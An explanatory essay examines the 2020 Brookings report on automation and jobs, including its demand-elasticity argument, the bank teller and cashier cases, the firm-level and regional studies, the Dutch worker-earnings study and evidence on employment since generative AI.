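# The 2020 Brookings report "Automation: A Guide for Policymakers"

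## The report and its argument about tasks, demand and jobs

*Automation: A Guide for Policymakers* is a short report on how automation affects jobs and workers, and what governments should do about it. The economists James Bessen (Boston University), Maarten Goos and Anna Salomons (Utrecht University), and Wiljan van den Berge (CPB Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis) wrote it for a conference on automation and the middle class that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, held on 12 December 2019. Brookings published the report in January 2020.

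US unemployment was then at historic lows, but more than 18 recent studies had predicted job losses from new technology. Andrew Yang was running for president on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. According to the institution's summary, *Automation and labor market institutions*, one of the questions behind the conference was whether such a payment was the right answer to automation.

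*Automation: A Guide for Policymakers* argues that automation will probably not cause mass unemployment for at least the next several decades. In the near term, it hurts workers who have to change jobs, and who often lose income, retrain or move house. Bessen had already taken this position in his solo paper *Automation and Jobs* (2019). In the conference handout on the paper, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2019) acknowledged that effects measured over a few years may not hold as the technology improves.

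The report supports its thesis partly with statistics from a table of eleven studies of employment and from the authors' own study of Dutch workers, who lost about 11 percent of a year's earnings after their employers automated. The rest of the support is an argument about how labour-saving machines can leave as many people in work as before, or more. This argument comes first in the report, and the brief policy advice, which favours help with changing jobs over preparation for mass unemployment, relies heavily on it.

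### Tasks and whole jobs

Bessen and colleagues use "automation" narrowly, to mean that a machine replaces human work in a particular task, one of the many distinct activities that make up a job. Automation may lead to displacement, which is a worker's loss of a job or of work because of a change at the employer, such as a new machine or a plant closure.

Much of what technology does to jobs falls outside that definition. The car ruined the carriage trade without automating it. Surgical robots and inventory software make surgeons and buyers better at their work. When Bessen and three co-authors surveyed AI startups in 2018, a significant number said that their products cut labour costs, but many more said that they improved what customers could do. The report notes that these other effects can widen inequality or entrench large firms, but sets them aside to concentrate on automation. This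 choice matters in the later discussion of bank tellers.

The report first criticizes forecasts that assume machines will do a job because they could do it. Its main target is the best-known of these forecasts, *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Frey and Osborne. They worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand, marking an occupation as automatable only if they judged that computer-controlled equipment could perform every task involved, given enough data. They then trained a statistical classifier on those labels and on nine measures of what an occupation requires, including manual dexterity, originality and negotiation, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Occupations with a probability of 0.7 or higher accounted for 47 percent of US employment.

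Accountants, loan officers and judicial law clerks all received a 1. Bessen and colleagues reply that nobody had fully automated any of those jobs by 2013, or even by 2020. To automate anything, a firm has to buy a technology and make it work, and it has no reason to do so if the technology costs more than the profit it adds. This is especially likely with early versions, which often perform poorly.

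This is only partly fair to Frey and Osborne. They wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they listed wages, capital prices, regulation and public resistance among the factors they had left out. But they also described high-probability occupations as likely to give way to computers "relatively soon", so readers had some excuse for taking the 47 percent as a forecast. The criticism of the labels is stronger. Frey and Osborne's own classifier gave judicial law clerks a probability of just 0.41, which casts doubt on one of the disputed labels.

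Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, compared the ratings with US employment from 2019 to 2024. In the 36 high-risk occupations that they could match, employment fell by 3 percent on average, with telemarketers down 51 percent and switchboard operators down 47 percent. The average counts every occupation equally, and employment of models rose 131 percent; without them the fall is about 6 percent. Medium-risk occupations also lost 6 percent, and low-risk ones did better than either group. So the ratings were somewhat informative, though not very informative about any single occupation. The sample is also unusual, because Broady and colleagues drew it from occupations at the two extremes of a different ranking, of how useful AI chatbots are in each job. The period includes the pandemic as well.

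Even when firms automate, they usually automate only some of a job's tasks. As evidence, Bessen traced the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census through to 2010. Many disappeared, but for different reasons. Boardinghouse keepers disappeared because people stopped wanting boardinghouses, and telegraph operators because newer technology made the telegraph obsolete. He attributes only the disappearance of elevator operators largely to automation, even though firms automated a great deal over those sixty years.

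The count depends heavily on how the disappearance of an occupation is classified. Telegraph operators, like elevator operators, lost their work to technology, but the count excludes them because the new machines replaced the whole telegraph service rather than the operators' tasks within it. The count also includes only occupations that disappeared entirely, so it would leave out an occupation that shrank by 90 percent.

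Loan officers are a good example of partial automation. Fair and Isaac introduced an automated credit score in 1956, and software can handle an application for a consumer credit card, where the data are standard. For a complicated business loan, however, an officer visits the premises, talks to the firm's customers, judges whether its managers are trustworthy, and monitors the loan afterward in case the bank should call it in. Similarly, General Electric automated its payroll accounting in 1954, but accountants still appraise assets and interpret changing tax law.

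Economists now apply the same distinction to AI. About ten years ago Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Since then US regulators have cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, yet the country is short of radiologists, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026). An ageing population accounts for part of the shortage, so the case supports the claim that a job can outlast the automation of its best-known task more strongly than the claim that automation creates demand for the job. The share of a job that machines cannot do also changes over time. Frey and Osborne named three obstacles to automation: perception and the handling of objects, creativity, and social intelligence. By 2026 Broady and colleagues judged that robotics and generative AI had reduced all three. *Automation: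 A Guide for Policymakers* said that even the most sophisticated technologies could not perform all the tasks of a typical worker, but it was describing the technology of 2020.

### Why employment can grow in an industry that automates

A machine that takes over part of a job reduces the labour needed for each unit of output. Whether the industry then needs fewer workers depends on how much more it sells. Bessen and colleagues illustrate this with American cotton textiles, where employment grew for more than a hundred years alongside rapid automation. Employment reached about 400,000 in 1940 and is below 20,000 today.

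Automation raised output per worker at about the same rate in both periods, but demand responded differently. In the early 1800s people owned very few clothes, and when competition made the mills pass their savings on as lower prices, people bought so much more cloth that the mills had to hire more workers. By the middle of the twentieth century people had full closets, upholstered furniture and curtains, and lower prices no longer increased sales much. Imports took some of the jobs in recent decades, but the report attributes most of the fall in employment to automation. According to Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold over the nineteenth century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold. In an interview with ITIF (2020), a technology think tank, he conceded that the result "might seem totally counterintuitive".

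The elasticity of demand puts a number on the customers' response. It is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Economists call demand elastic when the figure is above one and inelastic when it is below. In Bessen's model, one is also the line between gaining and losing jobs. Write *a* for the labour needed per unit of output and *e* for the elasticity. If competition holds the price to the cost of labour, then at a given wage the price moves in proportion to *a*. With a constant *e*, the quantity sold is proportional to a^(−e). Employment is quantity times labour per unit, so it varies as

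a × a^(−e) = a^(1−e)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new machine halves *a*, the labour needed for each unit, and so halves the price. If *e* is 1.5, sales rise to 2.83 times their old level and employment rises by 41 percent. If *e* is 0.5, sales rise to only 1.41 times their old level and employment falls by 29 percent. If *e* is 1, sales double and employment stays the same.

Why would elasticity fall as an industry matures? Bessen's answer goes back to Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who pointed out in 1844 that people value the same good differently in different uses. A first set of clothes is worth a great deal to its owner, curtains much less. Suppose, again for illustration, that the possible uses of cloth range evenly in value from nothing to $10 a yard, and that people buy for every use worth more than the price. At $9 a yard they buy for only a tenth of the uses, and a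 price cut of one percent adds about 9 percent to sales. At $1 they already buy for nine-tenths of them, and the same cut adds about a tenth of one percent. The elasticity passes through one at $5. Bessen proves that a crossing of this kind occurs for several common distributions of value, and he fitted one of them, the lognormal, to the consumption of three goods. His estimates of elasticity at the start and end of each series were these:

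| Good | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Employment in all three industries followed an "inverted U", rising for decades and then levelling off or falling. In *Automation and jobs*, a VoxEU column on the same model, Bessen concluded that industries with substantial unmet demand today are likely to add workers as they automate.

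One such history is enough to refute the claim that automation must shrink employment wherever it happens. All three together are much weaker evidence about which industries will grow next. Bessen already knew how employment in each industry had turned out when he fitted his curves, so the close fit is less impressive than it looks. The curves also can't be used to predict when employment in an industry will peak, since it peaked in car-making nearly a century later than in textiles. He acknowledges that his simple model of demand omits close substitutes, new products and the business cycle, and that it describes machines that make workers more productive, not machines that replace them completely. For automation to raise demand, prices also have to fall, and a firm with few competitors may keep the savings. In 2020 automation was reaching finance, retail and other services, and "Automation: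 A Guide for Policymakers" acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether demand there was elastic.

### Offsets in the rest of the economy

An industry can lose workers without any rise in national unemployment. When cloth gets cheaper, the mills' suppliers and customers, such as cotton growers and clothing makers, may hire more workers. National income also rises because the economy produces more with the same resources, and owners, workers and consumers spend some of the gain on other things. Anna Salomons, who co-wrote the report, and David Autor studied both effects in 2018. They found that productivity growth often reduces employment in the industry where it occurs, but that job gains in customer industries and from higher incomes more than offset the loss. They studied productivity growth in general, which has sources other than automation, so the finding is only indirect evidence about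 automation.

New tasks also help offset the work lost to automation, since people do paid work today that did not exist a few decades ago. The evidence for this offset was the thinnest, and Bessen and colleagues said that empirical research on how far new tasks make up for lost ones was only beginning. Autor has since become less confident. According to Broady and colleagues, he argued in 2022 that digital technology may no longer be creating new tasks as quickly as before.

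These offsets don't necessarily help the people who lost the work. If a mill cuts a job and a hospital two states away adds one, total national employment stays the same, but the mill worker has to retrain and move to take the new job, or go without it. The report sees this gap between the lost job and the new one as the real problem of automation.

### Cashiers and bank tellers since the report

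The report offered three examples to show that the textile pattern could recur with recent technology. Barcode scanners cut checkout times in grocery stores by 18 to 19 percent, yet the number of cashiers grew. Software for searching documents in lawsuits saved paralegals time, and their number grew too. Cash machines took over cash handling from bank tellers, and the number of tellers also grew. Frey and Osborne had put cashiers and paralegals in their high-risk group.

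Growth in the number of cashiers appears to be over. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number to fall by 9.9 percent between 2024 and 2034, from 3,157,200, according to figures relayed in Wagedex's *Cashiers*. The bureau's *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026) projects that total employment will rise by 3.1 percent over the same decade, and that retail trade will account for most of the losses in shrinking sectors. These projections do not isolate the effect of checkout technology.

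The tellers are the more instructive case, partly because they are so widely cited. Bessen pieced together the counts from scattered sources, and by 2015 economists were sharing them in posts such as Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). Oks (2026) explains the mechanism in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*. A transaction cost the bank 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 with a teller. As the machines spread, the average branch went from 21 tellers to about 13, which made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them. Oks quotes Autor's figures showing that from 1988 to 2004, tellers per branch fell by more than a third and the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent.

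Those two changes roughly cancel when multiplied together. This agrees with Schickling (2026), who describes teller employment in *Vanguard Chief Economist* as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010. The University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine* reports that the number of tellers doubled from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010. Autor also attributes some of the new branches to deregulation, so cheaper service was not the only reason tellers kept their jobs.

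The number of tellers fell after 2010. Oks counts 332,000 full-time tellers in that year, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. Broader counts are higher and show more of the fall coming later. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (October 2019) gave 472,000 tellers for 2018, over 10 percent more than in 2000, so the account that the 2020 report repeated still looked sound at the time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* gives 339,200 for 2025, about 28 percent below the 2018 figure if the two counts are comparable. The bureau projects a further fall of 13 percent by 2035. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the decline since 2010 at nearly 30 percent and the drop in job postings at almost two-thirds.

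Oks and Schickling both blame mobile banking, which removed the reason to visit a branch. In 2007, 36 percent of bank customers called the branch their main way of banking; by 2025, Schickling reports, 9 percent did. The number of US branches peaked above 90,000 in 2010 and has since dropped by roughly 20,000, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects tellers per branch to keep falling too, because video kiosks let one teller serve customers at several locations and newer cash machines can issue debit cards. For thirty years, growth in the number of branches made up for the shrinking staff at each one, but now the number of branches is also falling.

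Bessen and colleagues had allowed for this reversal, writing that automation can add jobs in an industry at one time and cut them at another. But tellers' jobs did not decline for the same reason as weavers' jobs. Nobody has shown that Americans' demand for banking was satisfied as it got cheaper. Customers instead found a substitute for the branch, and Bessen's model of demand leaves out close substitutes. In his classification of occupations from the 1950 census, tellers now look more like telegraph operators, whose technology became obsolete, than elevator operators, whose work was automated. Much of their decline might therefore not count as automation at all. This narrow definition simplifies the argument, but a government that watched only for machines taking over tellers' tasks would have missed most of what happened to them.

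## What studies of firms, industries and regions show about employment

Bessen and colleagues divide the fear of mass unemployment into a strong and a weak hypothesis. The strong hypothesis is that automation reduces employment in the firms or industries that adopt it. The weak hypothesis is that employment there may still grow, but more slowly than it would have without automation. Suppose a firm's workforce is growing by 4 percent a year, and after the firm automates it grows by only 2 percent a year. Five years later the firm has 10 percent more workers, rather than the 22 percent more it would have had without automating, which fits the weak hypothesis but not the strong one.

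The weak hypothesis is harder to test because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Strictly speaking, neither hypothesis is about unemployment in the whole economy, because other firms may gain or lose workers at the same time.

### The table of eleven studies

Bessen and colleagues rely mainly on a table of eleven studies from 2014 to 2019, which they sort into three groups:

| Group | Technology | Place | Effect on employment |
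|---|---|---|---|
| IT and AI | Broadband | Norway | Gains for skilled workers |
| IT and AI | Large IT investments | US | Gains in services, finance and trade; losses in manufacturing |
| IT and AI | Computers, after a tax break | UK | Gains in trade and finance |
| IT and AI | Automation patents | US | Gains in services; losses in manufacturing |
| Automation | Innovation | 53 countries | None |
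| Automation | Spikes in automation spending | France | Gains |
| Robots | Industrial robots | US | Losses |
| Robots | Industrial robots | Germany | None |
| Robots | Industrial robots | Canada | Gains |
| Robots | Industrial robots | Germany, as listed | None |
| Robots | Industrial robots | Spain | Gains at firms with robots; losses at other firms |

Bessen and colleagues concluded that the overall evidence does not support even the weak hypothesis, because "only one of the twelve papers", the American robot study, found large losses in all industries. Their table lists eleven papers; the twelfth may be their own Dutch study.

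Much of the table isn't about automation as Bessen, Goos and colleagues define it. Broadband does not take over a particular task from a worker, and "innovation" includes new products. Their later paper, *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (2020), found that workers lost income after their employers automated but not after their employers invested in computers. Studies of IT spending are therefore a poor guide to the effects of automation.

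The study of American patents has the same problem. Mann and Püttmann counted a patent as automation if it described a technology that works independently, a definition that covered 90 percent of patents in computers and communications. Coelli and co-authors later counted only inventions that could replace workers in their current tasks. With that definition, they found job losses in the exposed industries and regions between 1980 and 2010, according to Pascual Restrepo's 2023 review of the field, *Automation: Theory, Evidence, and Outlook*. Restrepo co-wrote the American robot study, so he is not a neutral judge, but the stricter definition is also closer to the one Bessen and colleagues use.

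Two of the table's three zeros are also less reassuring than they look. The table lists Graetz and Michaels under Germany, but they compared industries in many countries. Their estimates imply that going from no robots to as many as carmakers use is associated with an 18 to 39 percent fall in an industry's employment. The margin of error is so wide that the true effect could be zero or a large loss, so "unknown" would be more accurate than the table's "none". Dauth and co-authors, who did study Germany, found that each additional robot removed about two manufacturing jobs from a region. Total employment there held steady because young people entering the labour market found work in business services instead.

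Counting results also gives every study the same weight, however small or imprecise. The table does show that studies had not regularly found large job losses by 2019. But the studies are too mixed to rule out the weak hypothesis, which is only that growth slows.

### Growth at firms that automate

Bessen and colleagues reject the strong hypothesis based on their own Dutch data. They compared firms that had an automation event with firms that never had one. An automation event is a year in which a firm's spending on automation jumped to at least three times its usual share of costs. The automating firms grew faster both before and after the event.

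But faster growth before the event can't be a result of it. More likely, firms that are already growing choose to automate. The July 2020 paper covered 35,567 firms, of which 10,422 had an event, and put the difference in employment growth at 1.8 to 2.1 percent a year. It cautioned that this gap "does not rule out" that automation saves labour when it happens. To examine the timing, the researchers followed only the automating firms, each from three years before its event to four years after. Employment grew more slowly after the event and even appeared to shrink. The drop was larger in manufacturing, though the estimates there were less precise. *Firm-Level Automation*, a short companion paper by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, also reports that growth "slows markedly" around the event.

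This fits the weak hypothesis, and possibly the strong one too, but it doesn't prove either, and the July paper calls the results purely descriptive. For instance, firms may automate when demand is at its highest, in which case their growth would have slowed anyway. Results depend on the choice of method in other countries as well. Bonfiglioli and co-authors found that French firms with robots added more workers than firms without them, but found a decline in employment when they used an event study or compared firms by how heavily they had invested.

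### Losses at rival firms and in exposed regions

Even if firms that automate reliably grow, total employment in their industry may fall. In France, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo found that manufacturers using robots increased employment by about 10 percent. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka found a similar gain in Spain. In both countries, the adopters expanded at the expense of their competitors. For example, if ten firms employ 100 people each, and one automates and grows to 110 while the other nine each shrink to 98, the industry loses eight jobs.

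Restrepo gives a formula that explains why this is common. Treating a firm's workers as a single group, the change in its employment relative to firms that do not automate is roughly

(*ε* − *λ*) × *g* − *d*

Here *g* is the percentage gain in productivity, *d* is the percentage of the workers' tasks that machines take over, *ε* is the elasticity of demand for the firm's own products, and *λ* measures how readily the firm shifts work from costlier tasks to cheaper ones. For example, if productivity rises by 3 percent, machines take over 17 percent of tasks, and *λ* is 0.5, employment rises by 11.5 percent when *ε* is 10 but falls by 12.5 percent when *ε* is 2.

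A single firm can easily face an elasticity of 10, because a small price cut attracts customers from its rivals, but an industry as a whole cannot grow that way. Automating firms can therefore grow even in an industry with the mature, inelastic demand that, in Bessen's account of the textile mills, makes the industry's employment fall.

In a footnote, Restrepo rejects the emphasis on demand elasticity for questions about the national economy. He argues that elasticity determines which firms and industries gain work from others, which has no clear effect on total employment. In his view, the national effect depends on how large the productivity gains are compared with the work that machines take over, and on how easily workers can move to other tasks. This weakens the report's use of the textile story to reassure readers about the whole country, but it also means that a shrinking industry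 is not proof of national harm.

Some economists compare regions instead, which captures losses at rival firms nearby. Acemoglu and Restrepo studied American commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.8 percent and the share of people with jobs by 0.4 percentage points, relative to other zones. Theirs is the only study in the table with clearly negative results. But comparing regions leaves out gains that the whole country shares, such as cheaper cars, so it cannot give a national total either. Results also vary with the machine and the country. When American metalworking shops adopted computer-controlled machine tools, metalworking jobs disappeared in the exposed zones, but total manufacturing employment did not fall.

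In 2022 Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to get closer to a national answer by comparing 500 groups of Americans, defined by age, sex, education, race and birthplace. Employment rates fell by 4.4 percentage points, relative to other groups, in groups that lost 10 percent more of their tasks to automation between 1980 and 2016. That is a large effect over 36 years, and it is hard to reconcile with the report's dismissal of the weak hypothesis. It is still unclear whether other people's gains made up for these losses.

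### The forecast for the next two decades

The writer Martin Ford argued in *Rise of the Robots* (2015) that this time is different because machines now improve much faster. Bessen and colleagues replied that the effects in their table would probably persist "for at least a couple decades", or until about 2040. They based this on the depth of human wants and on how slowly elasticity has changed in the past.

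The report's example for human wants is John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that within a hundred years people would work fifteen hours a week. Keynes was right about productivity. By 1977 Americans could have produced the average income of 1930 in fifteen hours a week. They chose to buy more instead of working less, and by the time of the report the average week in the rich countries of the OECD was 34 hours. In November 2026 the average on US private payrolls was 34.4 hours, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

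Keynes's mistake is good evidence that people keep wanting more, but weaker evidence that meeting those wants will keep requiring human work, since people could buy more and more from industries that employ hardly anyone. Bessen and colleagues accept that this could happen if machines learn to do whole jobs or if new occupations stop appearing, but they call such possibilities "a long way off".

The argument from elasticity is more doubtful. In Bessen's model, elasticity falls as prices do, and textile prices took generations to fall. If AI made a service cheaper in ten years by as much as the mills made cloth cheaper in a hundred, its elasticity could drop just as quickly, and the industry might go from adding workers to cutting them within a decade. The slow changes of the past therefore don't show that workers would be safe from the fast change Ford had in mind. The report also points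 out that faster technical change brings faster job growth where demand is highly elastic, but by the same arithmetic it brings faster job losses where demand is inelastic.

The forecast also assumed that much professional judgment, such as a loan officer's, would remain beyond machines for some time. Machines have since improved far faster than that. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that AI systems solved 4.4 percent of the problems in a software engineering test in 2023 and 71.7 percent in 2024. It also cites a 2025 test of economically valuable tasks in which AI matched or beat experienced professionals nearly half the time. The models of 2026 are better still. These tests set out each task in advance, so they do not show that AI can do a whole job, but they do cover work that the report expected people to keep doing.

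### Employment since the arrival of generative AI

Almost seven years into the two decades the forecast covers, there is no mass unemployment. The US unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* reached a similar conclusion based on changes in the labour market since ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

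However, the unemployment rate is an incomplete test because it counts only people who are looking for work. It fell in November partly because people stopped looking, and the labour force shrank by 1 million over the year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). None of this is clear evidence that AI is replacing workers. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, few of which a chatbot could do, and investment in AI helped manufacturers add 13,000. Carl Weinberg, an economist at High Frequency Economics, saw the same figures as a sign of full employment, with few people left to hire.

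National totals can also hide losses in small groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for such losses in records from ADP, a payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over, and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 percent across these firms and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, which is at most a mild slowdown.

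Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15 percent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The declines among young workers were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, and did not appear where people use it mainly to help them do the tasks.

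Firms did this by hiring fewer beginners rather than by dismissing more of them. People who are never hired are not displaced in the report's sense, so this harm falls outside its main concern, which is workers who have to change jobs. The hiring pattern matches what human resources executives told the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), that they see the effects of AI more in unfilled jobs than in dismissals. SIEPR puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026.

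Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their figures do not establish that AI caused the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The gap remains when they account for interest rates and remote work, and when they leave out technology firms. But exposed occupations also tend to employ graduates, and accounting for education halves the gap from 18 percentage points to 9. With all their adjustments together it is 8 points, which could be due to chance. Education might be the cause, or graduates might simply be the people whose book knowledge AI replaces most easily. Some of the gap also emerged before ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls claims of harm to particular groups premature.

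The best evidence against AI as the cause comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from eleven highly exposed occupations, including accounting, software development and customer support. The researchers linked the answers to official records and compared workers who had taken up chatbots with similar workers who had not, before and after chatbots arrived. They ruled out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 2 percent in either direction two years after ChatGPT's launch. They found no significant effect in any of the occupations.

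They also found the same decline in early-career employment as in the United States, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for it. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and lost young workers at the same rate as others. There were also some signs of the new tasks that Bessen and colleagues had hoped would replace lost ones. About 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI programmes had taken on new work, such as checking AI output.

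This is stronger evidence than a comparison of occupations because it compares firms that use AI with firms that do not. However, the records stop in December 2024, so they miss the more capable systems of the past two years. Many workers in the comparison group also used AI, since about 40 percent had used chatbots on the job even where the employer did nothing to promote them. If employers everywhere are putting off hiring because they expect AI to improve, adopters and non-adopters will cut back alike, and comparing them will show no effect.

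## The Dutch study of workers whose employers automated

The total number of jobs can hold steady even when some workers lose theirs. In *Automatic Reaction*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2019) used Dutch records to trace individual workers' earnings after their employers automated. The 11 percent loss that the Brookings report relies on is this study's average over five years, or about 3,800 euros per worker.

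### Automation events and the control group

Statistics Netherlands asks firms each year what they spend on automation. Its survey covers every private firm outside finance with more than 50 employees, and a sample of smaller ones. The researchers linked the answers from 2000–2016 to official records of workers' pay, employers and benefits. They kept the 36,490 firms with at least three years of answers, which together employed about 5 million people a year.

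In the survey, "automation costs" means spending on automation services from outside suppliers, including custom software but not off-the-shelf licences. Firms and suppliers told the researchers that the money pays for things like self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. The sums are usually small, averaging 0.44 percent of a firm's other costs, or about 950 euros per worker.

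Firms tend to spend this money in bursts, because a big automation project is hard to reverse and disrupts work whatever its size. The researchers took a burst as a sign that a firm had changed how it works. In full, the threefold rule for an automation event is

automation costs that year ÷ average yearly total of other costs ≥ 3 × the firm's average automation share in its other years

Suppose a firm has other costs of 10 million euros a year and usually spends 40,000 euros on automation. A year in which it spends 120,000 euros or more on automation is an automation event. Most firms that had an event had only one in the 17 years. In the firms whose workers the study followed, automation spending jumped from about 440 euros per worker to about 1,900.

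The researchers then estimated what the workers would have earned without the event. Their control group was workers at firms that had their own event at least five years later, because firms that never had one were growing more slowly anyway. For example, they compared workers at a firm that automated in 2003 with workers at firms that automated in 2008 or later.

The study compared incumbent workers, meaning those with at least three years at the firm. Such workers nearly always had permanent contracts in the Netherlands, and their firms probably hadn't hired them with the new machines in mind. The researchers also matched workers by sector, calendar year and pay in each of the three years before the event. The final sample had 102,599 incumbent workers at automating firms and 944,396 in the control group.

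The estimated effect is the difference between two changes:

effect in year *t* = (*A*ₜ − *A*₀) − (*C*ₜ − *C*₀)

Here *A* is average earnings at the automating firms, *C* is average earnings in the control group, and the subscript 0 marks the year before the event. If both averages start at 100, and three years later *A* is 102 and *C* is 104, the effect is a loss of 2 percent.

The comparison measures the effect of automation only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Their earnings did so before the event, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had matched workers on pay in those same years. The timing of events is better evidence, because it was hard to predict. A statistical model using firms' size, pay and workforce predicted the year of an event only 3 to 4 percent better than chance. The researchers also assigned fake events to random firms and years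 100 times. In each year after the event, at most two of the 100 runs gave an effect as large as the real one.

But even if outsiders can't predict the date, it may be tied to other changes at the firm. A firm might automate in the same year that it drops a product line, and some of its workers would then have left anyway. Bessen and colleagues treat the dates as random only from the workers' point of view. Workers don't choose the date, but the firm's other plans still affect them. The researchers checked for this by removing firms that merged, split or restructured, and the losses barely changed. The losses were somewhat smaller without firms that seemed to have a new manager, so changes of management may explain a little of the harm.

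### How the losses add up

Workers at automating firms lost 0.9 percent of their earnings in the year of the event, and more in each later year. The rounded figures that Bessen and colleagues gave in July 2020 show how the yearly losses make up the total:

1 + 1.5 + 2 + 2.5 + 3 = 10 percent of one year's earnings

The headline figure is a five-year total. It represents an average loss of about 2 percent a year, not a pay cut of a tenth, where earnings normally grow by 1.6 percent a year. The loss was still growing when the measurements stopped, so the full loss is probably larger than the five-year total.

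The total was 8 percent in the January 2019 version, 11 percent in September 2019, 10 percent in July 2020, and 9 percent in the article that Bessen and colleagues published in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025. The Brookings report used the highest of the four, but the differences are small compared with the statistical uncertainty. For men alone, the September 2019 estimate was a loss of 1.5 percent a year, with a margin of error of plus or minus about 1.1 points.

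The report attributes the loss to non-employment, meaning days without a job as an employee. Workers at automating firms had 18 more such days over the five years than the control group's 82. The report says daily wages did not change for workers who stayed or for those who left.

The days out of work don't fully account for the lost earnings. Eighteen days is 5 percent of a calendar year, or 7 percent of a year of 260 working days, but the loss was 11 percent of a year's earnings. The gap is wider in the July 2020 version, which has 13 days and a loss of 10 percent. A small fall in daily pay could account for the rest. A fall of 1 percent could easily go undetected in any single year, but over five years it would add 5 points to the total. The researchers were more cautious in the July 2020 version, where they reported no "strong evidence" of an effect on daily wages and wrote that non-employment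 "largely" explained the loss.

Roesch (2024), in *Post-Automation Workforce Dynamics in (Non-)Multinationals*, also studied spikes in automation costs in Dutch data, and did find changes in pay among workers who stayed. Their wages fell by 1.4 percent at domestic firms, mostly among the less educated, and rose by 2 percent at multinationals, changes that can offset each other in an average across all firms.

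### How many workers leave because of automation

Bessen and colleagues put "cumulative separations" over the five years at less than 13 percent. This cannot be the total share of incumbent workers who left their firms, though it reads that way. In the control group, where no automation event had happened, 9.6 percent of workers left in the first year and 8.8 percent in the fifth. At those rates, about 38 percent would be gone after five years.

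The 13 percent must be the *extra* departures at automating firms. In the September 2019 paper, the rate of leaving at these firms was 2.1 percentage points higher than in the control group in the first year (an estimate that could be due to chance) and 3.6 points higher in the fifth. If the gap widened steadily, the five yearly gaps sum to about 14 points, close to the report's figure. BenefitsPRO's *Higher skilled workers more likely to leave when firms automate* (2019) also presented extra departures as total departures, saying of the January 2019 version that 8.5 percent of incumbent workers "will have left" after five years. The similar figure in the July 2020 version, 12.5 percent, is the share of workers at automating firms who leave in the fifth year alone, compared with 8.8 percent in the control group.

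The 13 percent figure is probably too high, even as a count of extra departures. A yearly rate of leaving applies only to workers still at the firm, and some of those whom automation pushes out early would have left later anyway. Compounding the rates instead of adding them, and again assuming steady change between the first year and the fifth, gives 47 percent gone from automating firms and 38 percent from the others, or about 9 extra departures per 100 workers.

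The report uses the 13 percent to estimate how many workers automation displaces across the whole workforce. In any year about 9 percent of incumbent workers are at a firm with an automation event, and 0.09 × 0.13 is roughly 1 percent. The multiplication is sound because the 13 percent includes only departures caused by automation. With 9 extra leavers per 100 instead of 13, the result is 0.8 percent. By comparison, Abbring and co-authors estimated in 2002 that about 4 percent of workers a year lose their jobs because of their employers' economic troubles.

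Either way, automation displaced far fewer people than ordinary business trouble did, at least in the years studied. But the two numbers measure different things. The Dutch records don't distinguish quits from layoffs, so the 1 percent may include people who left for something better. That figure also leaves out automation that happens gradually, without a spike in spending.

The 3,800 euros is an average loss over all incumbent workers at automating firms, most of whom would have stayed, or left, regardless. If the whole loss fell on the workers who left because of automation, each would have lost about 30,000 euros, or 80 percent of a year's earnings, using the report's 13 percent. Using 9 percent, it would be about 43,000 euros, or 1.2 years' earnings. These are rough upper figures, because some people who stayed may have lost income too. Still, a few workers losing most of a year's pay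 would need different help than if everyone lost 2 percent a year.

### The comparison with mass layoffs

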